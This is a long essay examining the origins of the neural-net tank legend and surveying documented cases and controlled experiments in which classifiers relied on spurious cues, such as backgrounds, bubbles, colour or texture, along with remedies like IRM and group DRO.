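It is unclear whether the system recognised tanks or something that went with them. The ten filters used a version of statistical correlation, which measures how closely two curves rise and fall together. Adding a constant to one of the curves leaves a true correlation unchanged, so average brightness was probably not the cue. Other differences between the two sets, such as vegetation, snow or the scale of the picture, could have been. The contractor lists the kinds of background, from featureless ground to shrubs, trees and patchy snow, but does not record when or in what light the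 tank pictures were taken.

The engineers investigated which filters best separated tanks from backgrounds. With one set of curves it was the sixth, and with another the second and third. This would have helped them build a better system for the same pictures. But each filter was an abstract curve applied to a wave of light, so no one can tell from the sixth filter's success whether it was responding to a turret or to the ground under it.

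The contractor acknowledged that it had few pictures and that most showed civilian subjects. It also said that training until no errors remained might have been "over-training", because it forced the system to accommodate very poor examples. This is close to what researchers now call overfitting. The contractor complained that companies in the field tended to choose test photographs that suited their own machines, "since good results promote any program". It proposed a shared library with many examples of each target, in different surroundings and seasons and on film of different quality. Such a library would have been a good defence against the mistake in the tank story, although the contractor didn't mention any such mistake.

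### Philco's tank detector

Philco, an electronics company with a laboratory in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, had worked on recognizing tanks in photographs a few years earlier. The Army Signal Corps paid it to study "screening", a first pass through a large supply of photographs to pick out the areas a person should look at. A progress report by Harley, Bryan and colleagues (1963) covers the work from September 1962 to February 1963. Kanal and Randall (1964) published the resulting classifier in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*.

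Laveen Kanal explained the idea again in 1991, in the foreword to a book on neural networks that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes at length. Rosenblatt had wanted to train networks of several layers, but Kanal thought that his group's paper on the subject was murky and had no procedure that reliably settled on an answer. Philco avoided the problem by calculating the weights instead of training them. Small units each looked at one patch of the picture, with the patches overlapping, and measured simple features there. The classifier then worked on two levels:

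1. For each local area $j$, it multiplied the features $f_{ji}$ by weights $w_{ji}$ and added them up. If the total exceeded a threshold $t_j$, it set the area's decision $d_j$ to 1, meaning that the area looked like part of a target, and otherwise to 0.
2. It then multiplied these local decisions by a further set of weights $v_j$ and reported a target if $\sum_j v_j d_j$ exceeded a final threshold $T$.

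The engineers estimated the weights statistically from sample pictures of targets and of other scenes. This method protects against false cues no better than training does. If all the sample targets had been in shadow, either method would have given large weights to features associated with shadow.

What did protect Philco, at least from average brightness, was a step that came before the classifier. The Laplacian is a mathematical operation that compares each point with its neighbours. For a picture with intensity $f(x,y)$, a common version is

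$$L(x,y) = f(x{+}1,y)+f(x{-}1,y)+f(x,y{+}1)+f(x,y{-}1)-4f(x,y).$$

If a point has intensity 100 and its four neighbours are all 90, the Laplacian is $360-400=-40$. If brighter sunlight adds 50 to every intensity, the Laplacian is still $560-600=-40$. Any amount added to the whole picture cancels because it is added four times and subtracted four times. A steady change in brightness from one side of the picture to the other also cancels, because what one neighbour gains the opposite neighbour loses. Only abrupt changes survive, mainly edges and fine detail. Harley and colleagues wrote that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with gradual variations that they thought mattered little for screening.

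On this evidence, Philco's classifier could hardly have sorted pictures by overall brightness. It could have used shadows, the cue in the version Dreyfus printed, because the edge of a shadow is an abrupt change and the Laplacian keeps it. A wood photographed in sunshine would have many such edges and the same wood under cloud would have few, so a classifier could tell the pictures apart by counting edges, without ever finding a tank.

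*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is therefore too confident when it claims in its introduction that the project behind the story could not have had the problem, because its researchers had constructed their data correctly. In the body of the essay, Branwen writes more carefully that the published photographs appear to have been taken from low altitude and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting. If the lighting really was similar, shadows would not have separated the two kinds of picture either. But that judgement relies on photographs in an old conference paper, so it is less certain than the cancellation in the Laplacian, which anyone can verify by calculation.

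Kanal remembered the project as a success. He wrote that the method worked so well on tanks in aerial photographs that the Army agency paying for it decided to classify the final reports, so the team couldn't publish those results. The work had been open until then. The money Philco had been promised for the next stage then went to a different group, which wanted to recognise targets optically. Kanal was writing about his own work almost thirty years later, and an army might also classify a report because it reveals the army's interests, however well the machine performs. Still, he worked on the project himself, and he mentions no embarrassment over the photographs.

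### Fredkin's remark

Edward Fredkin has given the most specific account of where the story came from. In the early 1960s he founded a company in Los Angeles that worked on digitising images, partly for military customers. In February 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described how a "random net" could learn to detect the tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin commented that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

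Fredkin reported seeing only that the two pictures differed in brightness. His explanation for the net's success was a conjecture he made as a member of the audience. The speaker could have tested it by showing the net the same field in sunshine without tanks, but Fredkin doesn't say whether anybody did, or who the speaker was. Branwen argues that Fredkin, who was well connected in a small field, would have heard if someone had later proved him right, and would have said so in the email. That is reasonable, but Fredkin would also have had no confirmation to report if nobody had ever checked.

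Fredkin's account is slightly more credible because he put the tanks in sunshine, as the Dreyfus brothers did in 1992. By 2013 the cloudy version was the common one, and Yudkowsky, to whom Fredkin was writing, had told it that way himself, so Fredkin was not simply repeating him. But the story has the tanks either in sunshine or under cloud, so the match with the Dreyfus version could easily be luck. Fredkin was also recalling an afternoon from fifty years earlier that had since become the basis of a famous story.

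### Was it the Philco network?

Branwen combines the two accounts. In this reconstruction, Fredkin hears Kanal and Randall, or a colleague, present the tank detector sometime between 1960 and 1963 and asks his question, which nobody in the room can answer. People repeat the question because it is a good objection, and after a few retellings they describe the possible flaw as one the detector actually had. The Army classifies the results, so the Philco team can't correct the rumour. Later tellers invent the missing details, such as how the mistake was discovered, until a version reaches Dreyfus.

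The date and the subject fit. Kanal placed the design of the network in 1962 and 1963, which is about fifty years before Fredkin's email, and few groups can have been giving talks on neural networks and tanks. The fit gets worse in the details:

- Fredkin remembered a random net that its makers trained. Researchers used "random" for perceptrons because of their random internal wiring, and Murray describes the Mark I in just this way. Philco designed its features statistically and calculated its weights.
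- Fredkin described two pictures of one field, with and without tanks. Philco worked from a collection of aerial photographs of targets and other scenes.
- Fredkin's objection was about overall brightness, which Philco's engineers were already taking steps to remove.

Branwen suggests that Fredkin's question may have been why Philco published results on black-and-white images in 1964. But the progress report that Harley and colleagues finished in March 1963 already has an appendix on the Laplacian, so Fredkin would have had to ask the question early. Philco may also have needed no prompting, since other laboratories were removing grey tones without any known influence from Fredkin. Duda and Munson (1967), in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, describe a photographic process for doing so at the Stanford Research Institute, intended to suppress fine detail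 and leave a solid outline around the important features of a landscape.

The speaker may have come from that institute. Brain, Childress and colleagues worked there on recognising objects in aerial photographs for the Army's signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, for which Stanford was also developing Minos II. *Automatic Photo Reading* (Hawkins and Munsey, 1963) describes work closer to Los Angeles, at a Ford Motor Company laboratory in Newport Beach, on counting simple objects in aerial photographs. It presents the method as an economical alternative to complex electronic "brains", so Hawkins and Munsey are unlikely to have been promoting a random net. Nothing connects Fredkin with any of these people, and the speaker may have come from a group that does not appear in the files.

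The reconstruction also relies too heavily on the Army's secrecy to explain why Harley, Kanal and Randall never denied the rumour. They published a paper on automatic screening in 1968, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They could therefore write about the subject in general, even if they couldn't give their best results. Perhaps they never heard the rumour, or it was about somebody else.

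Fredkin's remark could have started the story whichever network he was looking at. Audiences at technical talks often raise objections like his, and "perhaps it only learned the brightness" easily becomes "it only learned the brightness". That half of the reconstruction is plausible and supported by a named person's testimony. The link to Philco is a guess based on a shared subject and an approximate date.

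### What is missing from the files

The absence of any recorded failure counts against the story, but only moderately. Contractors in this field did write down bad results. The 1966 report, for example, records that its system scored 52.1% at telling symmetrical figures from slightly asymmetrical ones, barely better than chance. If a customer had sent back a tank detector because it detected the weather instead of tanks, somebody would probably have recorded that too.

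None of the surviving documents describes an external test of a tank detector, so a network could also have relied on the weather without anyone finding out. In the 1966 project, a difference between the tank pictures and the backgrounds could have inflated the scores without showing in the report. The documents are better evidence against the story's ending, with its angry generals and returned equipment, than against the error itself.

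The record also has obvious gaps. Philco's final reports, which would contain the period's best results on tanks, were secret when Kanal wrote about them in 1991, and nobody who has searched for the story's origin has produced them. The Army's Tactical Target Recognizer appears in O'Connor's account only as a name on a list. A programme from a Los Angeles meeting in the early 1960s that listed a paper on tanks and random nets would be better evidence of the story's origin than all the later retellings.

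These records give little support to a version of the story set in the 1970s. The documented tank projects date from 1962 to 1966, and NPIC had dropped the perceptron by the end of that period. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the mathematical limits of single-layer perceptrons, after which, according to O'Connor, research and government funding went dormant for many years. A military neural network in the 1970s is still possible, and NPIC kept paying for other kinds of automatic target recognition, which can pick up false cues just as easily. But someone who heard the story in a 1975 lecture was more likely hearing about the 1960s. There is even less support for the artillery detail, since artillery is not among the targets in Murray's experiments or in the contractor's 1966 list, which includes tanks, trucks, dams, bridges and whole cities.

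## First-hand reports: cases described by people who were there

No surviving record from the 1960s describes a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. Several researchers, however, have described other networks that relied on the wrong cue, including some they built themselves. Their memories may be faulty, especially after decades, but most of them name a project that others can look into.

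### Bach's chorales

Marvin Minsky begins the Web of Stories interview in which he tells his vague version of the tank story with a case he had looked into himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell written pages of Bach chorales from pages of chorales by students at the local conservatory. When the friend showed him the data, Minsky noticed that the pages in one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner. The others, which he thought were the students', usually had four quarter notes there. The friend checked the pages and told Minsky that he had guessed right.

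A perceptron could easily have used this cue. A whole note is a hollow oval, while four quarter notes are four solid ovals with stems, so the quarter notes put much more ink in the corner. A single unit with large weights on that part of the page could separate the two sets, which would be far easier to learn than anything about harmony.

It is less clear what the friend confirmed. Going through the pages could show him that the corner notes separated the two sets. To find out whether the machine was using them, he would have had to cover the corners and run it again, and Minsky doesn't mention such a test. Minsky is also inconsistent about which corner it was, saying first the left and then the right. If it was the right corner and each page held a complete chorale, the machine was using the last bar, and the way a composer ends a piece is at least a feature of the music.

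Minsky gives no date and doesn't name his friend. A plausible guess is that the friend was Augusto Gamba, a physicist in Genoa who built a perceptron-like machine around 1960. Minsky and Papert named a type of perceptron after him in their 1969 book.

### A road without grass

Dean Pomerleau has described a failure of his own network in more detail. In 1991 he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, working on ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle using pictures from a camera. The network was tiny by later standards, with just under 5,000 connections. A picture of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units that represented steering directions. On each trip Pomerleau drove for a few minutes while the network learned to match his steering, and then he let it drive.

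One day the vehicle, a military Humvee, approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. Back in the laboratory, he tested how the network responded to many images. He concluded that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, so the look of the bridge disrupted its steering. Pomerleau told the story in 2016 to Davide Castelvecchi, a reporter for *Nature*, whose article also appeared in *Scientific American* as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

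This is better evidence than Minsky's, because Pomerleau varied the network's input and observed how it responded. The grass was also a sensible cue, since it runs alongside the road and may be easier to make out than the road's markings, particularly in an image only 32 pixels wide. If grass lined both sides of the whole training road, a network that followed the grass would have steered the same way as one that followed the tarmac until they came to a bridge.

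The story comes only from Pomerleau, speaking 25 years later, but he was studying the network at the time. He told Castelvecchi that part of his thesis was to work out what the network was doing, and he completed that thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), within about a year of the swerve. DARPA supported the work, and one of the offices that monitored its contracts was TACOM, the US Army's tank and vehicle command. So in the year that the BBC broadcast the tank story, a neural network partly funded by the US military did fail because it relied on the scenery.

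### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-documented case comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home, where care would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. These included a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each medical finding a weight and adds up the weights to estimate a risk.

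The team had the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They built the models from 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record included 46 findings from the start of the patient's stay, such as age, blood pressure, and whether the patient had asthma.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, described what happened next in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). One night the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they probably seek help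 sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The team chose logistic regression over the network for use on patients, even though the network was their most accurate model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that they were less worried about the asthma problem, which they could have fixed by, for example, retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, than about similar patterns that nobody had found. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk, and no one would have known. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team could see that weight and change it.

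### How solid the asthma case is

The asthma pattern itself is well established. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found it again. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ records whether the patient died, the $x_j$ are the findings, and $g$ converts the predicted probability into a score. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much one finding raises or lowers the score, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to look through them all, and the one for asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

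So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. In his 2017 talk, Caruana added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had been right to worry about patterns they hadn't seen.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, but in his talk Caruana presented this as what the doctors thought had probably happened. The 46 findings don't include treatment, so the models could not be used to check it. The way conditions were recorded may also have contributed to the pattern. Cooper and colleagues note that the database recorded a condition as absent if the patient's chart did not mention it. If staff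 took a less thorough history from patients who arrived close to death, asthma would look safer than it was. The doctors' account is still the more natural one, and both could be true.

No one showed that the neural network had learned the pattern, either. The 2015 paper says it had "certainly" learned it, because the rule learner had. Caruana was "pretty sure" in one 2017 talk and wrote "probably" in the slides for another. The team could have tested this by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, but none of the three accounts mentions such a test. The inference is reasonable, because asthma was one of the network's inputs and the pattern was in the data. But people who say that a neural network learned that asthma was protective are repeating an inference. The researchers saw the pattern itself in the rules and in the logistic regression.

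Giving up the network sacrificed less accuracy than one might expect. Caruana and colleagues compare models by their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one set of patients, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues compared the models at the cut-offs that mattered for sending people home and found no statistically significant difference between logistic regression and any other method.

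### Why more testing would not have helped

In the tank story, the Pentagon exposes the fault by taking new photographs, but testing on new patients from another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma problem. Doctors there would also have rushed asthmatics into intensive care, and the asthmatics would again have done well. The correlation held for hospital patients in general and would have failed only when doctors acted on the prediction and sent the asthmatics home.

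The researchers knew about this weakness in general terms. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues describe the rule learner and point out that the database contained only hospitalized patients. Any model built from it therefore had to assume that patients who rarely died in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption two years later. Both studies included asthma among the patient findings, but neither paper reports the asthma rule, which would have been a good example of how the assumption could fail.

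Test results from Ambrosino and colleagues show how good such a model could look. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die. The researchers met this target by making the program treat a wrong "low risk" label as 30 times worse than a wrong "high risk" one. The resulting rules labelled 1,521 patients in the test records "low risk", and 15 of them, just under 1%, had died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the figure doesn't directly show how they would have fared at home.

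To compare home and hospital treatment properly, researchers would have had to assign patients to one or the other at random. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some very ill people would have had to stay at home. They suggested giving the prediction tool to some doctors and not to others, then comparing how their patients fared. This would have tested the effect of the tool's advice, although harm to a small group such as asthmatics might not have shown up in the average result.

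Whether the asthma rule was a mistake depends on what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its future costs should want to know that asthmatics with pneumonia usually survive with normal treatment. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that treatment. In this second use, asthma was a proxy for intensive care, which patients might not have received if doctors had followed the model.

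The repair is also harder than it looks. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat an asthmatic like an otherwise identical patient without asthma, although the doctors believed that asthmatics were in more danger. A doctor would have to estimate the right value, because the data included no asthmatics who had stayed at home. The repaired model would also tend to score slightly worse on the held-out test, where asthma was in fact associated with survival. Caruana and colleagues list removing the asthma finding before training as one possible repair for a network, but in his later talk Caruana said that removing such findings would not solve the problem. He doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that the model would learn part of the same effect from related findings, such as wheezing. He preferred to keep the finding in, so that the model would attach the effect to it and an expert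 could correct it.

### Bubbles and boats

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, has described a case that closely resembles the tank story. His group wanted a classifier that could recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class. The students he hired to photograph them worked through one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day, so the bubbles also differed between classes.

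The classifier did surprisingly well, but when the group drew a heatmap, they found that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich already knew the tank story, and in a comment quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

As with the tanks and the clouds, the order of work had tied each class to particular days. Held-out pictures could not have revealed this, because the students had taken them in the same sessions as the training pictures. Dietterich advised always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had drawn vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and been almost useless for identifying the class. Random order would have protected equally well against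 a change in the lamp or a smear on the lens, even if nobody had thought of them.

The main gap in Dietterich's account is its lack of numbers. The heatmap showed which parts of the images the classifier used. New photographs of the same insects in fresh alcohol would have shown how much of its accuracy came from the bubbles, but he doesn't report taking any. Still, there is little reason to doubt his account, because he was describing his own project and had nothing to gain from the story.

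Gidi Shperber wrote about a similar problem in 2017, after a machine learning contest on Kaggle. The task was to identify the fish in photographs taken aboard fishing boats. According to the summary in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, networks already trained on a large general image collection solved the problem almost immediately on the photographs provided, then failed on the ones used for scoring. The boat in a picture was enough to predict the kind of fish, presumably because each boat tended to catch the same species. If so, the correlation existed at sea as well as in the data, but a network that had learned it would still have been useless on a boat it had never seen.

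Ordinary held-out data didn't reveal the problem in these two cases. Branwen remarks that it did in most of the real cases he collected, so that those arguably aren't examples of the tank story. Here, a heatmap revealed that one network was relying on bubbles. In the fisheries contest, the organisers had in effect set an external test. The scoring photographs must have differed systematically from the others, or a network that did well on one set would have done well on both.

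### A horse and some dogs

Animals have made similar mistakes. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions and published his results in 1907. Hans did well unless the questioner didn't know the answer or blinkers hid the questioner from him.

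Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly when Hans had to start tapping and straightened up when he reached the right number. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose, he could start and stop the tapping himself. The evidence here is stronger than in any of the machine cases above, because Pfungst both removed the cue and produced it himself. Asking Hans new sums had never exposed the problem, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

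The evidence for the story of the Soviet anti-tank dogs is much weaker. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The dogs supposedly ran to Soviet tanks instead, because the trainers had used Soviet tanks and the dogs had learned how those tanks smelled. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists this as a real case of dataset bias, but describes it in a single sentence and names no witness. It gives the mistake as one of several reasons the programme failed, and does not say whether the dogs recognised the smell of diesel fuel or the fuel canisters.

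Another problem with the diesel explanation is that many Soviet tanks in service in 1941, including the common T-26, ran on petrol, as the German ones did. The explanation works only if the trainers used newer diesel tanks. The programme was real, but this explanation for its failure may be another story that people repeat because it is appealing.

### Why the reports give no rate

The first-hand reports show that classifiers and similar systems do pick up unintended cues, even when experts build them. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many projects went well or how many failed without anyone noticing. People also choose which failures to talk about. They are more likely to describe a network that relied on bubbles than one that lost three points of accuracy because of the background, though they also keep some striking failures quiet out of embarrassment.

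Branwen thinks that serious cases are rare. If biased data often made working systems useless, he argues, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need to repeat a fiction from fifty years ago. This is a fair point about systems in use, because people caught all the machine failures described here during development or testing. But they caught several by luck. Minsky happened to look at the corner of a page, and people noticed the asthma pattern because one of the eight methods produced rules that they could read.

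He also argues that the problem tends to correct itself, because a system that makes such errors also produces new examples to learn from. This could work for a car that swerves at a bridge, if somebody adds the bridge to the training data. It would not have worked for the pneumonia models, because their database covered only hospital patients. An asthmatic who followed the advice to stay at home and died there would never have appeared in it.

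## Controlled experiments: false cues planted on purpose

In several of the first-hand cases, such as the Bach chorales and the pneumonia network, people found a suspicious cue in the data and inferred that the network was using it. Researchers can test such an inference directly by planting the cue themselves. They train a classifier on data in which a chosen cue, such as a colour or a background, matches the label all or most of the time. Then they test it on examples where the cue no longer matches but the intended feature is still present. The loss of accuracy shows how much the classifier relied on the cue.

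Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure this reliance directly. They take pictures that lack the cue $c$ and that the classifier $f$ doesn't assign to class $j$, the class that had the cue in training. They add the cue and count how many pictures the classifier now assigns to $j$:

$$SC = P\big[f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

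A score near 1 means that adding the cue nearly always changes the answer. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known planted cue is the snow in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They had written LIME, a program that explains a classifier's answer about a picture. LIME hides patches of the picture, records how the answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. To test whether such explanations would help people notice a bad classifier, they deliberately made one.

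The researchers picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two animals apart, using the output of an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. Early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, so snow was probably much easier to learn than the shape of a wolf's face. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

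The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and made mistakes on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

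| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that just looked at the pictures twice. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without any explanation.

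Ribeiro and his co-authors wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", and the snow rule was in their small logistic regression, not in Google's network. People often retell the experiment as the story of a network that accidentally learned to detect snow. Researchers also leave out that the flaw was deliberate. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite the experiment as having shown that an Inception model relied on snow.

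*Why Should I Trust You?* also describes an accidental case, which would make a better example. A classifier was trained on a standard collection of online posts to tell writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. It had relied on message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many of these words and retrained it, its score fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts and rose to 69.0% on the websites. The paper remarks that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this fault.

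They also planted much weaker cues, adding ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. Each feature was present in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the final test data, each was equally common in both classes. They trained many classifiers and found pairs whose held-out scores differed by no more than 0.1 points but whose final scores differed by at least 5. A cue doesn't have to separate the classes perfectly, as the weather does in the tank story, to make a held-out score misleading.

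### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, planted a cue that was more reliable during training than the intended feature. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set.

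With ordinary training, the network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test. A rule that used only colour would score about 85% and 10%, so the network was relying almost entirely on colour. (The extra two points in training probably came from memorising some of the examples.)

This was the right rule for the training data. If colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%, then when the two disagree, colour is right in

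$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 65\%$$

of cases. The best strategy is to ignore the digit completely. The experiment therefore can't show that networks prefer colour to shape when both are equally reliable, as tanks and clouds were in the story. It shows how badly a network can fail after learning exactly what its training data rewarded.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses the difference between the two training sets. The digit is equally reliable in both, but colour is not, so a network that goes by colour should be more confident in one set than in the other. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), penalises this. In its practical form, it minimises

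$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big),$$

where $R^e$ is the loss on training set $e$, $\Phi$ is the network, $w$ is a number that multiplies its output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if slightly strengthening or weakening the network's output would not improve the fit to either set. With this method the network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey digits.

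The remedy did not work reliably. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that on digits with two colours for each label, it did no better than ordinary training in any arrangement. A network trained on grey digits had no difficulty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) documents more failures of the remedy's practical form on coloured digits. Researchers have kept using the coloured digits as a test.

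### Birds on the wrong background

For the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them on to new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. The bird itself was supposed to give the right answer every time, so a network could reach higher training accuracy by learning to recognise the bird than by relying on the background.

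They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and measured its accuracy separately on the four combinations of bird and background. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. They also tried a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

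Here $\hat{P}_g$ is the training data in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
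| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Averages like these would not have alerted anyone to the problem. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the pictures, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

After one pass of ordinary training, the network correctly classified only 6.7% of the pictures in its worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was apparently relying almost entirely on the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly and reached 60% on the worst group, so it had learned something about the birds, but the background still misled it. The theory of why training favours some cues over others partly explains why it learned the background first.

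Group DRO worked well only when a penalty or an early stop kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Otherwise, a large network can get every training picture right, including the 56 rare ones, and then no group has a high loss left to reduce. Group DRO's 86.0% accuracy shows that the rare pictures were not simply too hard for this kind of network.

The method's main limitation is that somebody has to know the cue and mark which training pictures have it. Dietterich's group could not have used the method against the bubbles, because they didn't know about the bubbles until they drew a heatmap.

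Waterbirds is still used, though it has flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels. It also reports that worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most existing methods after a moderate change in which species made up the rare groups, so those methods were less robust than their scores suggested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes conventionally trained networks that still attended to the background in Waterbirds, and reports better results on the dataset when language guided the training.

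Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves. Experiments like theirs show what training does when the data contain a strong false cue, but they can't show how many ordinary collections contain one. They also found similar gaps in two collections where they had planted nothing. In a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people were men, and a network that classified hair colour scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. In a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" tended to go with contradictions, and the corresponding scores were 82.5% and 65.7%. The researchers picked these collections because they already suspected the correlations, so the results don't show how common such cues are either.

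### Texture against shape

Changing only the test pictures shows what a network has learned from ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks this way after training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. The researchers separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, and made 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

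Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, but ResNet-50 chose it only 22.1% of the time, and three other networks between 17% and 43%. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, so a substantial number of answers matched neither and are not included in these figures.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the category, and this network chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture had therefore come largely from the training data, not the network's design. The new network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the right category was among its first five guesses 82.6% of the time, down from 92.9%.

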